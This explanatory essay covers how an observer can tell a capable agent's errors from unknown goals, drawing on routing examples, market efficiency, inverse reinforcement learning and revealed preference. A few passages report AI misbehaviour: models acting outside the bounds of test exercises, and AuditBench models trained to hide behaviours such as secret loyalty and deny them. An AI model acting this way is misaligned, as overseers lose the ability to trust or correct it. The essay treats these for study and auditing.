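# Telling a superhuman agent's errors apart from goals the observer does not know

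## Why an apparent mistake may be an unknown preference

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a driver, an investor, a chess program or an AI system. Observers often infer the goal from the actions. To do this, they have to assume something about how well the agent chooses, because a competent agent with an unusual goal can act exactly like a clumsy agent with an ordinary one. The problem gets harder when the agent is better at the task than the observer, who then has less reason to trust their judgment that an action was a mistake. Financial economists gave the problem its best-known form around 1970, when they asked how anyone could tell whether a stock market sets the right prices.

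### The forty-minute road

Suppose a delivery company tells a routing agent, a program that picks roads for its vans, to minimise delivery time. The agent sends a van down a road that takes 40 minutes, although a 30-minute road to the same address is open. Someone at the depot notices and wants to know why.

The agent may have made an error, meaning an act that serves its own goal worse than another option it could have found and taken. Perhaps it pursues only speed, and its search for routes stopped before it reached the shorter road. Or it may have a hidden goal, one that the observer has not accounted for. If its training also penalised left turns across traffic, and those on the shorter road count as 12 extra minutes, the agent treats that road as taking 42 minutes and prefers the longer one at 40. The remaining possibility is that the observer made the mistake, failing to see why the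 act was good for the assumed goal. The longer road might leave the van beside its next six stops, so the whole round takes 240 minutes instead of 245.

In every one of these stories, the van takes the 40-minute road. From the trip alone, the observer can tell that at least one of three assumptions is false, but not which one: that the agent's goal is delivery time, that it pursues this goal well, and that the observer has judged the two roads correctly.

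Suppose that before the trip the observer assigned a 90% probability to everything being in order, 6% to an error of this kind, 3% to a hidden goal of this kind and 1% to having misjudged the roads. The trip rules out the first possibility and leaves the other three in the same proportions, so their probabilities become 60%, 30% and 10%. Error is now the most likely explanation only because the observer already thought it more likely than the other two. Watching longer may not help, because formal results show that even a complete record of an agent's choices can be insufficient to separate its goal from its competence.

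Several explanations can apply at once, as they did for the delivery routes described in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017). UPS, the American delivery company, built software to order its drivers' stops, and laboratory tests of the first version indicated savings. A team then followed the recommended routes in a car for several months and concluded that drivers could not use them. Part of the trouble was the map, which misplaced customers and gave wrong travel times. But the drivers' habits also served purposes that the model left out. Drivers kept to a regular pattern, which let them avoid a school when it released its students and find packages in the order the van was loaded. They also served business customers early. UPS had been delivering for about a century but had few rules for what made a route good.

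The engineers added the goals they had missed to the model. They limited how far a customer's place in the order could move from day to day, and they penalised left turns and zigzagging on busy streets, which make accidents more likely. With these changes and a corrected map, the software still beat the drivers on average, so some of the apparent waste in the drivers' routes was real. In October 2007, a vice president stopped a demonstration ride to ask whether UPS had for years been "telling our drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it".

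Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* describes a ride on which ORION, UPS's routing program, sent the driver past several homes with packages due, on the way to another delivery. The program had calculated the order of stops for the whole round, so passing those homes looks like a blunder to anyone judging one stop at a time.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) infers travellers' preferences from their trips across the world's road network. It applies inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that use behaviour to estimate an agent's reward function, or how much it values each outcome or act. A model in which drivers care only about travel time reproduced their exact route on about 39% of trips. Adding hand-designed penalties raised the figure to 43%, and a model with learned preferences reached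 about 50%. The study treats the improvement as evidence of what travellers want besides speed, such as safety, scenery or fewer hills. That is a reasonable reading, but some of the gain could come from the model learning drivers' regular errors, or regular errors in the travel-time estimates, and counting them as preferences. According to a footnote, several reward functions can produce the same trips, so the method needs an extra rule to pick one.

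### The joint hypothesis problem

In *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), the economist Eugene Fama called a market efficient when its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Competition pushes prices toward this. A trader who learns that a share is worth more than its price will buy it, which raises the price until it reflects what the trader learned. After that, only information that nobody had before should move the price.

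Stocks can still differ in expected return, which is a stock's average gain, as a percentage of today's price, over all the ways the future might go. Investors dislike risk, especially the risk that a stock will collapse just when the rest of their finances are in trouble. They will hold such a stock only if it pays more on average, and economists call the extra the risk premium. A high average return can therefore be fair compensation for risk.

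Suppose a stock has earned 12% a year. To judge whether that is too much, an economist needs a model of what investors want. The usual starting point is the Capital Asset Pricing Model, in which the only risk that earns a premium is a stock's tendency to move with the market as a whole, measured by a number called beta. If a safe investment pays 3%, the market pays 5 percentage points more, and the stock's beta is 1, the model predicts a return of 3 + 1 × 5 = 8%. If the stock will be worth $112 on average a year from now, investors content with 8% should pay $103.70 for it today, but they are paying $100.

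The traders may have overlooked good news and set the price too low, which is an error. Or investors may want 12% because the stock carries a risk that beta does not capture, in which case $100 is the right price and the economist's model omits something, just as the depot omitted left turns. Or the economist may have misread the record. If the stock's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their average over 25 years has a standard error of 20/√25 = 4 points, as large as the gap between 12% and 8%. The true expected return could easily be 8%, in which case the price was right by the economist's own model.

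*The Great Divide over Market Efficiency*, a magazine article in Institutional Investor, explains that evidence against market efficiency and the Capital Asset Pricing Model taken together does not show whether to reject one, the other, or both. This is called the joint hypothesis problem, because a test of market efficiency also tests an assumed model of what investors want.

Fama derived it from the definition. The statement that prices fully reflect information, he argued, is too general to have testable consequences. To get one, write Φ for the information available today, *r* for the return a stock goes on to earn, and E(*r* | Φ) for the return that investors require given that information. The surprise is

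*z* = *r* − E(*r* | Φ),

and in an efficient market *z* should average zero, whatever part of Φ a trader tries to exploit. But nobody observes E(*r* | Φ). It comes from a theory of risk. With the 8% theory, the stock's surprises average 4 points a year and the market fails the test. With a theory on which investors require 12%, the same returns give surprises that average zero and the market passes.

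Cochrane and Moskowitz state the modern form of this point in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*. A stock's price is a sum over possible future states. Each term is the product of the probability investors give to the state, the weight they put on a dollar received in it, and what the stock pays there. Economists call the set of weights the stochastic discount factor. The price always multiplies the probabilities, which reflect what investors believe, by the weights, which reflect what they want.

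Suppose the $112 stock pays $140 in a boom and $84 in a slump, and the two are equally likely. Investors might price it at $100 because they discount every future dollar at 8% and wrongly believe that the chance of a slump is 57%. They might also price it at $100 if they know the chance is 50% but value a future dollar at $1.06 in a slump and $0.79 in a boom. The price alone therefore can't show whether investors are too pessimistic about the odds or value money more in a slump.

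Cochrane and Moskowitz conclude that some model of what investors want will always "explain" any price, but not that every such model is acceptable. An economist who calls a price irrational should say which models are plausible and then check whether they yield a premium large enough to account for the gap.

Fama's second review, also titled *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991), discussed new studies which found that returns were partly predictable. Some estimates put the predictable part at as much as 40% of the variation in returns over two to ten years. Irrational bubbles could produce that pattern, but so could sensible investors who demand more for bearing risk in bad times than in good ones. Fama also allowed that the pattern might be spurious, a product of data-dredging, which means searching a record until something turns up. He leaned towards the sensible-investor explanation because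 the swings appeared in bonds as well as stocks and followed business conditions. Yet he granted that existing tests did not establish it. He wrote that "market efficiency per se is not testable," and thought the joint hypothesis problem probably meant that no test could establish this explanation.

He thought the research was still worthwhile because economists who disagreed about efficiency had come to agree on many facts about returns. He also thought event studies, which look at how a price responds in the days around a particular announcement, gave much cleaner evidence than other research. Over one trading day, the difference between an 8% and a 12% yearly return is less than two hundredths of a percentage point, so the choice of model hardly matters when the news moves the price by 5%. The ambiguity is worst over long periods, because the effects of small differences in what investors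 are assumed to want add up.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, applied the idea of market efficiency to single agents. His entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, in the online reference work Arbital, defines efficiency relative to an observer. An agent is epistemically efficient within some domain if the observer cannot predict which way its estimates will be off. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but nobody should expect it to guess 10% too high, because it could do any reasoning that would reveal the bias to a human.

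Instrumental efficiency is the counterpart for choices. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy always does at least as well, under the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. The agent does not have to be perfect. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is efficient relative to almost every human player but not relative to the chess program Stockfish. A player who is only somewhat better than the observer is not efficient relative to them, because the player still makes blunders that the observer correctly recognizes. The gap has to be so wide that a bad-looking move makes the observer doubt their own analysis.

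Yudkowsky applies this to a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow strategy X, but the observer sees a strategy Y that should yield more paperclips. According to Arbital, the machine most likely won't use X. If it does, either Y has a flaw the observer missed, or X will yield more paperclips than the observer thought.

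Suppose the observer now sees the machine choose X. The two remaining explanations are both mistakes by the observer. The argument rules out a mistake by the machine because it assumes the machine is efficient and the observer has already thought of Y. It rules out hidden goals only by calling the machine a "paperclip maximiser", which takes its goal as given. That is reasonable in a thought experiment, or for a chess program whose builders set it to win, but not for an agent whose goal is in doubt. For such an agent, another possible explanation is that X scores better than Y on something the observer does not know the agent wants.

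In the routing example, after the 40-minute trip, the observer assigned 60% to agent error, 30% to a hidden goal and 10% to their own misjudgement. Suppose the observer now learns that the agent is efficient relative to them. That rules out error, so the other two probabilities rise in proportion, to 75% and 25%. Learning that the agent is very capable has made a hidden goal *more* likely. An observer who reasoned as in the paperclip case would instead have assigned 100% to their own misjudgement and looked for advantages of the longer road that they had missed.

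Efficiency is in any case a lot to assume, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that arguments about AI seldom need it.

### How far the comparison with markets goes

A novice who thinks a chess program has blundered is in much the same position as an amateur investor who thinks a heavily traded share is mispriced. Both should suspect their own analysis first. Calling either one an error also depends on an account of the program's or the investors' goals.

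The reasons for presuming competence are different, though. Market prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots a mispricing can profit by trading until it disappears. Decisions inside a company aren't corrected this way. Arbital notes that a share price often jumps when a firm dismisses its chief executive or drops a policy that many traders had known for years was a mistake. The price could already reflect the mistake, but traders had no way to profit by fixing it, so it continued. A single AI system is more like the company. No crowd of rivals profits by correcting its choices, so the case for trusting them has to rest on the system's record in the domain. Market prices also aren't choices among strategies, so asset markets have no counterpart to instrumental efficiency, which is the kind that matters for the van on the longer road.

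A market also has no goal of its own. When an economist explains the extra 4 points as a risk premium, the "preference" is a summary of what many people with different aims and opinions will accept. Fama pointed out that disagreement among investors does not show inefficiency unless some of them consistently evaluate the information better than the price reflects it. Economists also dispute whose preferences count. On one account that Cochrane and Moskowitz describe, markets sometimes split into compartments where only a few heavily indebted institutions set the price, and the premium then reflects the risk those institutions will bear. It at least makes sense to ask what the routing agent is pursuing, though an AI's behaviour may not come from a single coherent aim either.

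The largest difference is that investigators can often rerun an AI system with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a stock-market crash. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* uses the name "model forensics" for finding out why a model did something worrying. An investigator can read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, run the model again from the same point, or alter one detail of its situation and see whether the act changes. For the routing agent, that might mean removing the left turns from the shorter road on the map and asking for the route again. All this requires a reproducible incident, which is hard to get when the model was dealing with live outside services. According to the post, the approach should work on powerful systems but not on superintelligence. The post also acknowledges that "behavior underdetermines motivation",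 which is the joint hypothesis problem again.

A 2026 investigation by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows both the value and the limits of these tools. The company examined several incidents in which its models had acted outside the bounds of test exercises. It first relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they called their surroundings a simulation, and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct. Its researchers then reran the models on edited records, questioned them and examined their internal activity. The company changed its verdict to biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. However, the models' answers shifted with the wording of the question, edited reruns could not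 fully recreate the original setting, and the tools for reading internal activity sometimes produced false descriptions.

Questioning is the easiest of these methods to defeat. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a particular country, and trained them not to confess. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked directly.

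## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Suppose the depot can watch the routing agent indefinitely but cannot question it or look inside it. After enough trips, the depot has a complete table of the road the agent takes for every address, hour and state of the traffic. Computer scientists call such a table, which gives the agent's action in every situation, a policy. Two results from AI research and one from finance show that even a complete policy is not enough to determine whether the 40-minute road was an error or a preference.

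### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that watches a person and tries to work out what the person wants. They describe the person with two objects. The reward function, *R*, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, *p*, takes in a reward function and puts out a policy. Everything about how well or badly the person chooses belongs to the planner, including biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs. If π is the policy the observer has seen, a planner and a reward function fit it when

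*p*(*R*) = π.

The paper assumes the observer knows the whole policy and the environment perfectly. This removes one of the three worries in the depot example, since the observer cannot have misjudged the roads. Further watching is also useless, because the observer can already predict every trip.

Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem adds that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function, which is true by the definition of "able to produce".

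Behaviour alone cannot establish what an agent wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call the proof trivial. Behaviour depends on both what the agent wants and how well it chooses, so an observer can keep any theory of its goals by changing the theory of how well it chooses.

### Three explanations that always fit

A table with just two rows is enough to show how serious this problem is. For one address, the agent takes a 40-minute road instead of a 30-minute one, and for another it takes a 20-minute road instead of a 25-minute one. Armstrong and Mindermann build three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, including this one.

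A greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. If the reward function gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, this planner reproduces both rows. Under this explanation, the agent makes no errors and its goal is to do exactly what it does.

An indifferent planner outputs the same table of actions whatever the reward function is. Combining it with a reward function that is zero everywhere describes an agent that has habits but no goals.

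An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward. If it is paired with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, the pair fits the agent's behaviour but implies that the agent always does what it least wants to do.

| Planner | Reward for 40-minute road (taken) | Reward for 30-minute road | Reward for 20-minute road (taken) | Reward for 25-minute road | Was the 40-minute trip an error? |
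|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, nothing was at stake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Yes, like every other trip |

Nobody at the depot would believe any of these explanations, but the depot can't use the record to rule them out, because they match it perfectly. The believable explanations match it no better. The planner could be competent and prefer to avoid left turns, or it could aim only for speed and stop its search too early.

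Every believable explanation also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. Let −*p* be the planner that pursues the opposite of the reward function it is given, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. For example, if the record fits an agent that likes speed and is fairly good at achieving it, it fits equally well an agent that likes delay and is fairly bad at achieving it.

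### What a wrong explanation can cost

Suppose the depot builds a helper program to choose roads on the agent's behalf, according to what the agent wants. The helper's regret is the value of the best policy under the agent's true reward function, minus the value of the policy the helper follows. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on regret from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who studied agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy π the helper follows,

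max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*).

Under some reward function, the helper's regret is at least half the maximum possible. By Theorem 1, the agent's record cannot rule out that reward function.

The bound follows from comparing a reward function with its negative. Choose the *R* with the widest gap, *M*, between the best policy and the worst. Under *R*, the helper falls short of the best policy by some part of *M*. Under −*R*, the best and worst policies swap places, so the helper falls short by the rest of *M*. The two shortfalls add up to *M*, so at least one is *M*/2 or more. For example, if the agent must choose between two roads, one worth 1 and the other −1, then *M* is 2. A helper that always takes the same road risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever road the agent prefers, and no strategy can guarantee less.

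That is a worst case, not a forecast. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) illustrates a more ordinary loss. It simulates a system that recommends one video a day to each of 150 users. Whether users finished a video depended partly on their preferences and partly on their weakness for tricks such as cliffhangers. When the system knew both and picked the video each user was most likely to finish, users finished about 77% of the videos, but their average score was about −2.4, compared with zero for doing something else. When it picked the video they would like best, they finished only 46% but scored about +3. The model assumes that tricks give users no benefit, so the numbers only illustrate what happens when a system treats a weakness as a preference.

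### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

Many theories fit any body of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this approach, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

If a planner and reward function fit the policy, running the planner on the reward function produces that policy, so the pair cannot be much shorter than the policy itself. A few lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so all three are within a few lines of the simplest possible explanation. Flipping the signs also takes only a few lines, so simplicity barely distinguishes a sensible explanation from the version with its signs flipped.

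Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a real person would be much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A sensible account would have to include answers to such questions, because the policy does not determine them.

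The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If aims and imperfect reasoning produce the behaviour, a sensible account could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. Suppose the agent's table covers a million trips, and the shortest program that generates it adds up the minutes for each route, adds 12 for the left turns and picks the route with the lowest total. A reward for "whatever the policy does" has to include that program plus a wrapper, so the sensible account is slightly shorter.

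How strongly simplicity favours the sensible account over one that needs a wrapper depends on the programming language. The usual rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so if the wrapper takes 40 bits, the sensible account is favoured by about a trillion to one. In a language with a built-in command for "whatever the policy does", the wrapper might take almost no bits. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which their preferred explanation is the single character 0. They restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like flipping a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

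Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising long running times does not rule out the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture, such as an agent that is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

### A utility function for any behaviour

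The problem would remain even if the observer knew that the agent chose well, which would rule out the bad planners that Theorem 1 relies on. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

In expected utility theory, a rational agent acts as if it had given each outcome a number, its utility, and took the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Some people argued that a superintelligent AI would have to look like this to humans, since it would have removed any inconsistency that a human could notice, and that such an agent would be dangerous. Shah replied that every agent already looks like this. Let *h* be the entire history of the world up to some moment and *a* an action, and define

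*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, and any departure lowers its total. (If departing could prolong the agent's run, the definition must also assign 0 to every step after the first departure.) The routing agent therefore maximises utility perfectly when it takes the 40-minute road on this particular Tuesday, after these particular deliveries, and so does a robot that only twitches, because it receives 1 for every twitch.

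This is the greedy planner's reward function, applied to whole histories instead of situations. But here it shows that even if the depot knew for certain that the agent made no errors, the record would still fit a very wide range of goals. Shah concluded that an argument that AI will have dangerous goals needs further facts, for example about what people are likely to build.

### Prices that fit any beliefs

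In finance, the counterpart of the reward function is the stochastic discount factor, which is made up of the weights that investors put on a dollar in each possible future state. The comparable theorem concerns arbitrage, a set of trades that costs nothing, cannot lose and may gain. If prices allow no arbitrage, at least one set of positive weights reproduces every price. The converse also holds, because if a dollar has a positive weight in every state, a package that never loses and sometimes gains must have a positive price, so nobody can get it free.

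Take the $100 stock that pays $140 in a boom and $84 in a slump, and add a bond that costs $92.59 and pays $100 either way. Let *b* be today's price of one dollar delivered only in a boom, and *s* the price of one delivered only in a slump. Then

140*b* + 84*s* = 100
100*b* + 100*s* = 92.59

which gives *b* = $0.397 and *s* = $0.529. To get the weight on a dollar in either state, an economist has to divide by the probability of that state, which the prices do not supply.

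| Assumed chance of a boom | Weight on a boom dollar | Weight on a slump dollar | What investors would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 43% | 0.93 | 0.93 | Indifferent to risk |
| 50% | 0.79 | 1.06 | Somewhat averse to slumps |
| 80% | 0.50 | 2.65 | Terrified of slumps |

Every row produces exactly the same prices. The top two rows are pessimism about the odds and a dislike of slumps, the explanations already given for the $100 price. Any other chance of a boom would add another row. *Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) makes the general point that, without additional assumptions, nobody can separate probabilities from discounting by looking at asset prices.

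Cochrane (2017) uses a common assumption from economic theory, that the discount factor is the growth of marginal utility, meaning how much more an extra dollar will matter to investors in a given future state than it does now. That ties the weights to how badly people need money in a slump, which economists can try to measure. But economists assume this about investors rather than inferring it from the prices.

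Unlike Theorem 1 and Shah's construction, which exclude nothing, the finance theorem rules out some prices. With the bond at $92.59, a stock price below $77.78 would let the stock beat the bond even in a slump, and a price above $129.63 would let the bond beat the stock even in a boom. Either would give traders an arbitrage. Every price in between fits some set of positive weights, so the theorem cannot detect mispricing within that range. Even ruling out the prices outside it requires assuming that investors always prefer more money to less.

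### What more watching can settle

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, have long known about a milder ambiguity that remains even when the agent chooses perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann follow Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) in dividing it into two parts. The first is only a matter of units, since doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, changes neither the agent's choices nor how its options rank. The second arises because the observer has seen the agent in too few environments, and watching an optimal agent in more of them can remove it.

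Suppose the depot knows that the routing agent chooses perfectly and cares only about minutes and left turns. The original trip shows that the agent treats the left turns on the 30-minute road as equivalent to more than 10 extra minutes. If roadworks lengthen the trip on the other road to 43 minutes and the agent switches to the road with the left turns, the penalty for those turns must be less than 13 minutes. More such trips can bring the depot's estimate of the penalty as close to 12 minutes as it likes.

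Recent papers have worked out how far this can go. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers a standard model in which better actions are more likely but not certain. In a single environment, even unlimited data on an expert's behaviour leaves the reward function open to changes of the form

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β E[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*),

where Φ attaches an arbitrary number to each state, *s*′ is the next state and β says how much the agent values the future. With β equal to 1, this would be like paying the agent 5 points for entering the ring road and taking 5 back when it leaves. Trips that start and end elsewhere have the same total as before, so the agent's choices do not change.

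With 100 situations and three roads in each, there are 300 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 200 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three roads must add up to 1 in every situation. The other 100 have to come from assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this count in general form and adds that an agent's beliefs and patience are also unknown. Researchers often assume that the agent's beliefs match the true odds. Where they can take the goal for granted, as with a player who is serving and wants to win the game, they can infer the beliefs instead.

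*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that watching an agent in different groups can also reduce the ambiguity about its rewards to one unknown shift per state, provided the groups change its circumstances enough. The observer can rule out any reward function that explains the agent's behaviour in one group but not in another. However, this method assumes a particular form of noisy rationality, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) still relies on some players being approximately optimal.

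All of this work assumes that the agent is competent, because without that assumption behaviour alone can't distinguish an error from a hidden goal. Suppose a second routing agent wants only speed but wrongly believes that those left turns take 12 minutes longer than they do. It adds 12 minutes because of this false belief, while the first agent adds them because it dislikes left turns. As long as the second agent never corrects its estimate, the two will choose the same road in every possible road network. Observers who assume competence can use roadworks and new maps to measure the 12 minutes more and more precisely, but they can't tell whether the agent dislikes left turns or is wrong about how long they take.

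An agent's beliefs can make its choices hard to predict even when the observer knows its goal and the agent is optimal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise a health outcome. It has learned exactly how the treatments work on its present patients, and is now to be used on patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. Two internal models of the disease agree about everything the AI has seen but differ about the new patients. In one model, the first treatment would succeed 20% of the time and the second 80%. In the other, the rates would be 80% and 40%. The AI's choice depends on which model it has learned, and its past behaviour does not reveal which. Bellot and colleagues also prove that past behaviour sometimes lets observers rule out particular choices in advance.

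### Restricting the possible goals

Shah's utility function rewards each act for being that act, which looks like a cheat. An obvious fix is to let utility depend only on outcomes, such as when the parcels arrive, and not on the whole history. Shah agrees that this would give expected utility theory more content, but sees no reason to assume that an AI's goals take that form. The assumption is risky in the depot example, because if only arrival times count and earlier is better, taking the 40-minute road is an error by definition, even if the agent cares about left turns. The fix also doesn't affect Theorem 1, which provides a planner for each reward function separately. Even if speed were the only goal allowed, some planner would still fit the record.

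Knowing what an agent *would* do in other circumstances does not by itself restore the content either, because the policy in both constructions already covers every circumstance. If the left turns vanish from the map and the agent switches to the 30-minute road, the contrived reward function has its 1 in a different place on that row. The depot could use a dislike of left turns to predict the switch from the other rows, which it could not do with the contrived function. This is a real advantage, but the depot has to assume that the agent's goal stays the same when the map changes.

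The most promising reply is to compare a goal with the effort needed to serve it. "Deliver everything as early as possible" is a short instruction, but finding a good order for a hundred stops takes a lot of computing. A reward for doing whatever the agent does is as long as the policy it explains, so it does not shorten the description. One could therefore find the least program length and computing time needed to score at least as well as the policy on the goal, and compare that with what is needed to state the goal and the agent's beliefs. The larger the gap, the more goal-directed the policy would be.

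This rules out the twitching robot's utility function. But it measures how well a policy serves a proposed goal, so it favours explanations in which the agent is competent. It also does little to distinguish the two routing agents, because a dislike and a false belief, each worth 12 minutes, take about equally long to describe. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a different measure, which works for a known utility function or a set of candidates that the observer has to choose.

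Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects to Shah on other grounds. Whether behaviour is coherent depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an observer can interpret it as coherent. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is deadlocked because one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other wants to go to the sea. The deadlocked couple will probably resolve their conflict and drive away. Similarly, an AI with conflicting preferences has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it, which makes some later behaviour more likely.

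That seems right, and it is a reason to look inside the agent when possible. But its inner workings need interpreting too, and Grace admits that it is not entirely clear which parts of a mechanism count as preferences. A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows the difficulty. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, Bob is playing as if he has them, and Alice calls. She might want the money and trust the odds, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and trust his confidence. In the first case, the program behind her choice would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. In the second, it would estimate that chance from Bob's manner and call if it was below 50%. Reading the program reveals which goal she has only if the number it labels as her chance of winning really is an estimate of that chance.

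### What the observer has to assume

To judge from an agent's policy that it has made an error, an observer needs to assume something about how well the agent chooses, what kinds of mistake it makes, which goals are plausible, and whether those goals stay fixed from one situation to the next. An observer who doesn't know what the agent believes needs to make assumptions about that too. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about goals and rationality "normative" because they include judgements about what counts as choosing well.

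Gorman and Armstrong express the shortfall as missing information. Writing *H* for the observer's uncertainty, measured in bits, they have

*H*(*R*, *p*) > *H*(π).

If an observer knows an agent's whole policy and thinks the agent is equally likely to dislike left turns or to misjudge them, the observer needs exactly one more bit of information to tell which is true. Observing the agent's trips cannot provide that bit, because the agent would make the same trips in either case.

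The observer cannot get the assumptions needed to tell errors from goals out of the behavioural record. Studying the agent's mistakes on tasks where its goal is obvious means assuming the goal. Asking the agent what it wants only adds another piece of behaviour, and for any goal, some planner would produce that answer. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes predicting what people do from working out what they want so that someone can satisfy it. An observer can predict an agent's behaviour perfectly and still not know what it wants.

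People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. One example, from Gorman and Armstrong, is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Such assumptions may work well between humans because humans resemble one another, but they may not carry over to a routing program.

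The depot can base its assumptions on how its engineers built the agent, rather than on the agent's behaviour. If the engineers' files show that training penalised left turns, a hidden goal becomes a much better explanation of the agent's choice of the 40-minute road. But the files only record what the engineers penalised, so the depot still has to assume that the penalty made the agent want to avoid left turns, and did not just teach it that they are slow.

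## First test: does the behaviour contradict itself?

An observer who does not know what an agent wants can still check whether its choices fit any stable goal. This requires weaker assumptions than identifying the goal. The observer assumes that the agent wants the same things from one choice to the next and would rather not give up money or time for nothing. If the choices conflict, either the agent has made an error, whatever its goal, or the observer has assumed something false.

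### Choices that go round in a circle

Suppose the routing agent also rents a parking bay for its van. It prefers bay A to bay B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay $1 to move to a bay it prefers. Starting in A, it pays $1 to move to C, another $1 to move to B, and a third to move back to A. The van is now where it started and the agent is $3 poorer. Economists call this a money pump, because the agent will pay another $3 to go round again. No set of values for the bays can explain these choices, since A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. The observer can tell this is an error without knowing what the agent likes about a parking bay, as long as the observer knows the agent would rather have the $3.

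Agents rarely state their preferences in pairs like this, but their purchases can reveal the same kind of circle. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example with three goods, which could be apples, loaves and cheeses. On the first day an apple costs $2, a loaf $1 and a cheese $4, and a shopper spends $11 on one apple, one loaf and two cheeses. On the second day an apple costs $2, a loaf $3 and a cheese $1, and the shopper spends $9 on one apple, two loaves and one cheese. The second basket would have cost $8 on the first day, and the first basket would have cost $7 on the second, so on each day the shopper could have bought the other basket and had money left over.

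A trader who owns the first basket can profit from this. On the first day the trader sells it to the shopper for $11 and buys the second basket at market prices for $8. On the second day the trader sells the second basket for $9 and buys the first one back for $7. The trader ends with the same basket and $5 more.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such circles. If an agent buys basket X when it could have afforded Y, the purchase reveals that X is at least as good for the agent as Y. Choosing X over Y and Y over Z likewise reveals that X is at least as good as Z. GARP requires that the agent then never buys Z when X costs less than Z.

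Afriat's theorem, which Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes as a basis for testing AI systems, says that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function in which more is better explains all of them. An equivalent condition is that the observer can find a value *u* for each basket, and a positive value λ for a dollar on each day, such that for any two days *s* and *t*

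*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket *s* on day *t* − cost of basket *t* on day *t*).

For the shopper, this gives *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −2λ₂. The first inequality makes the second basket worse than the first, but the second inequality makes it better, so no values satisfy both.

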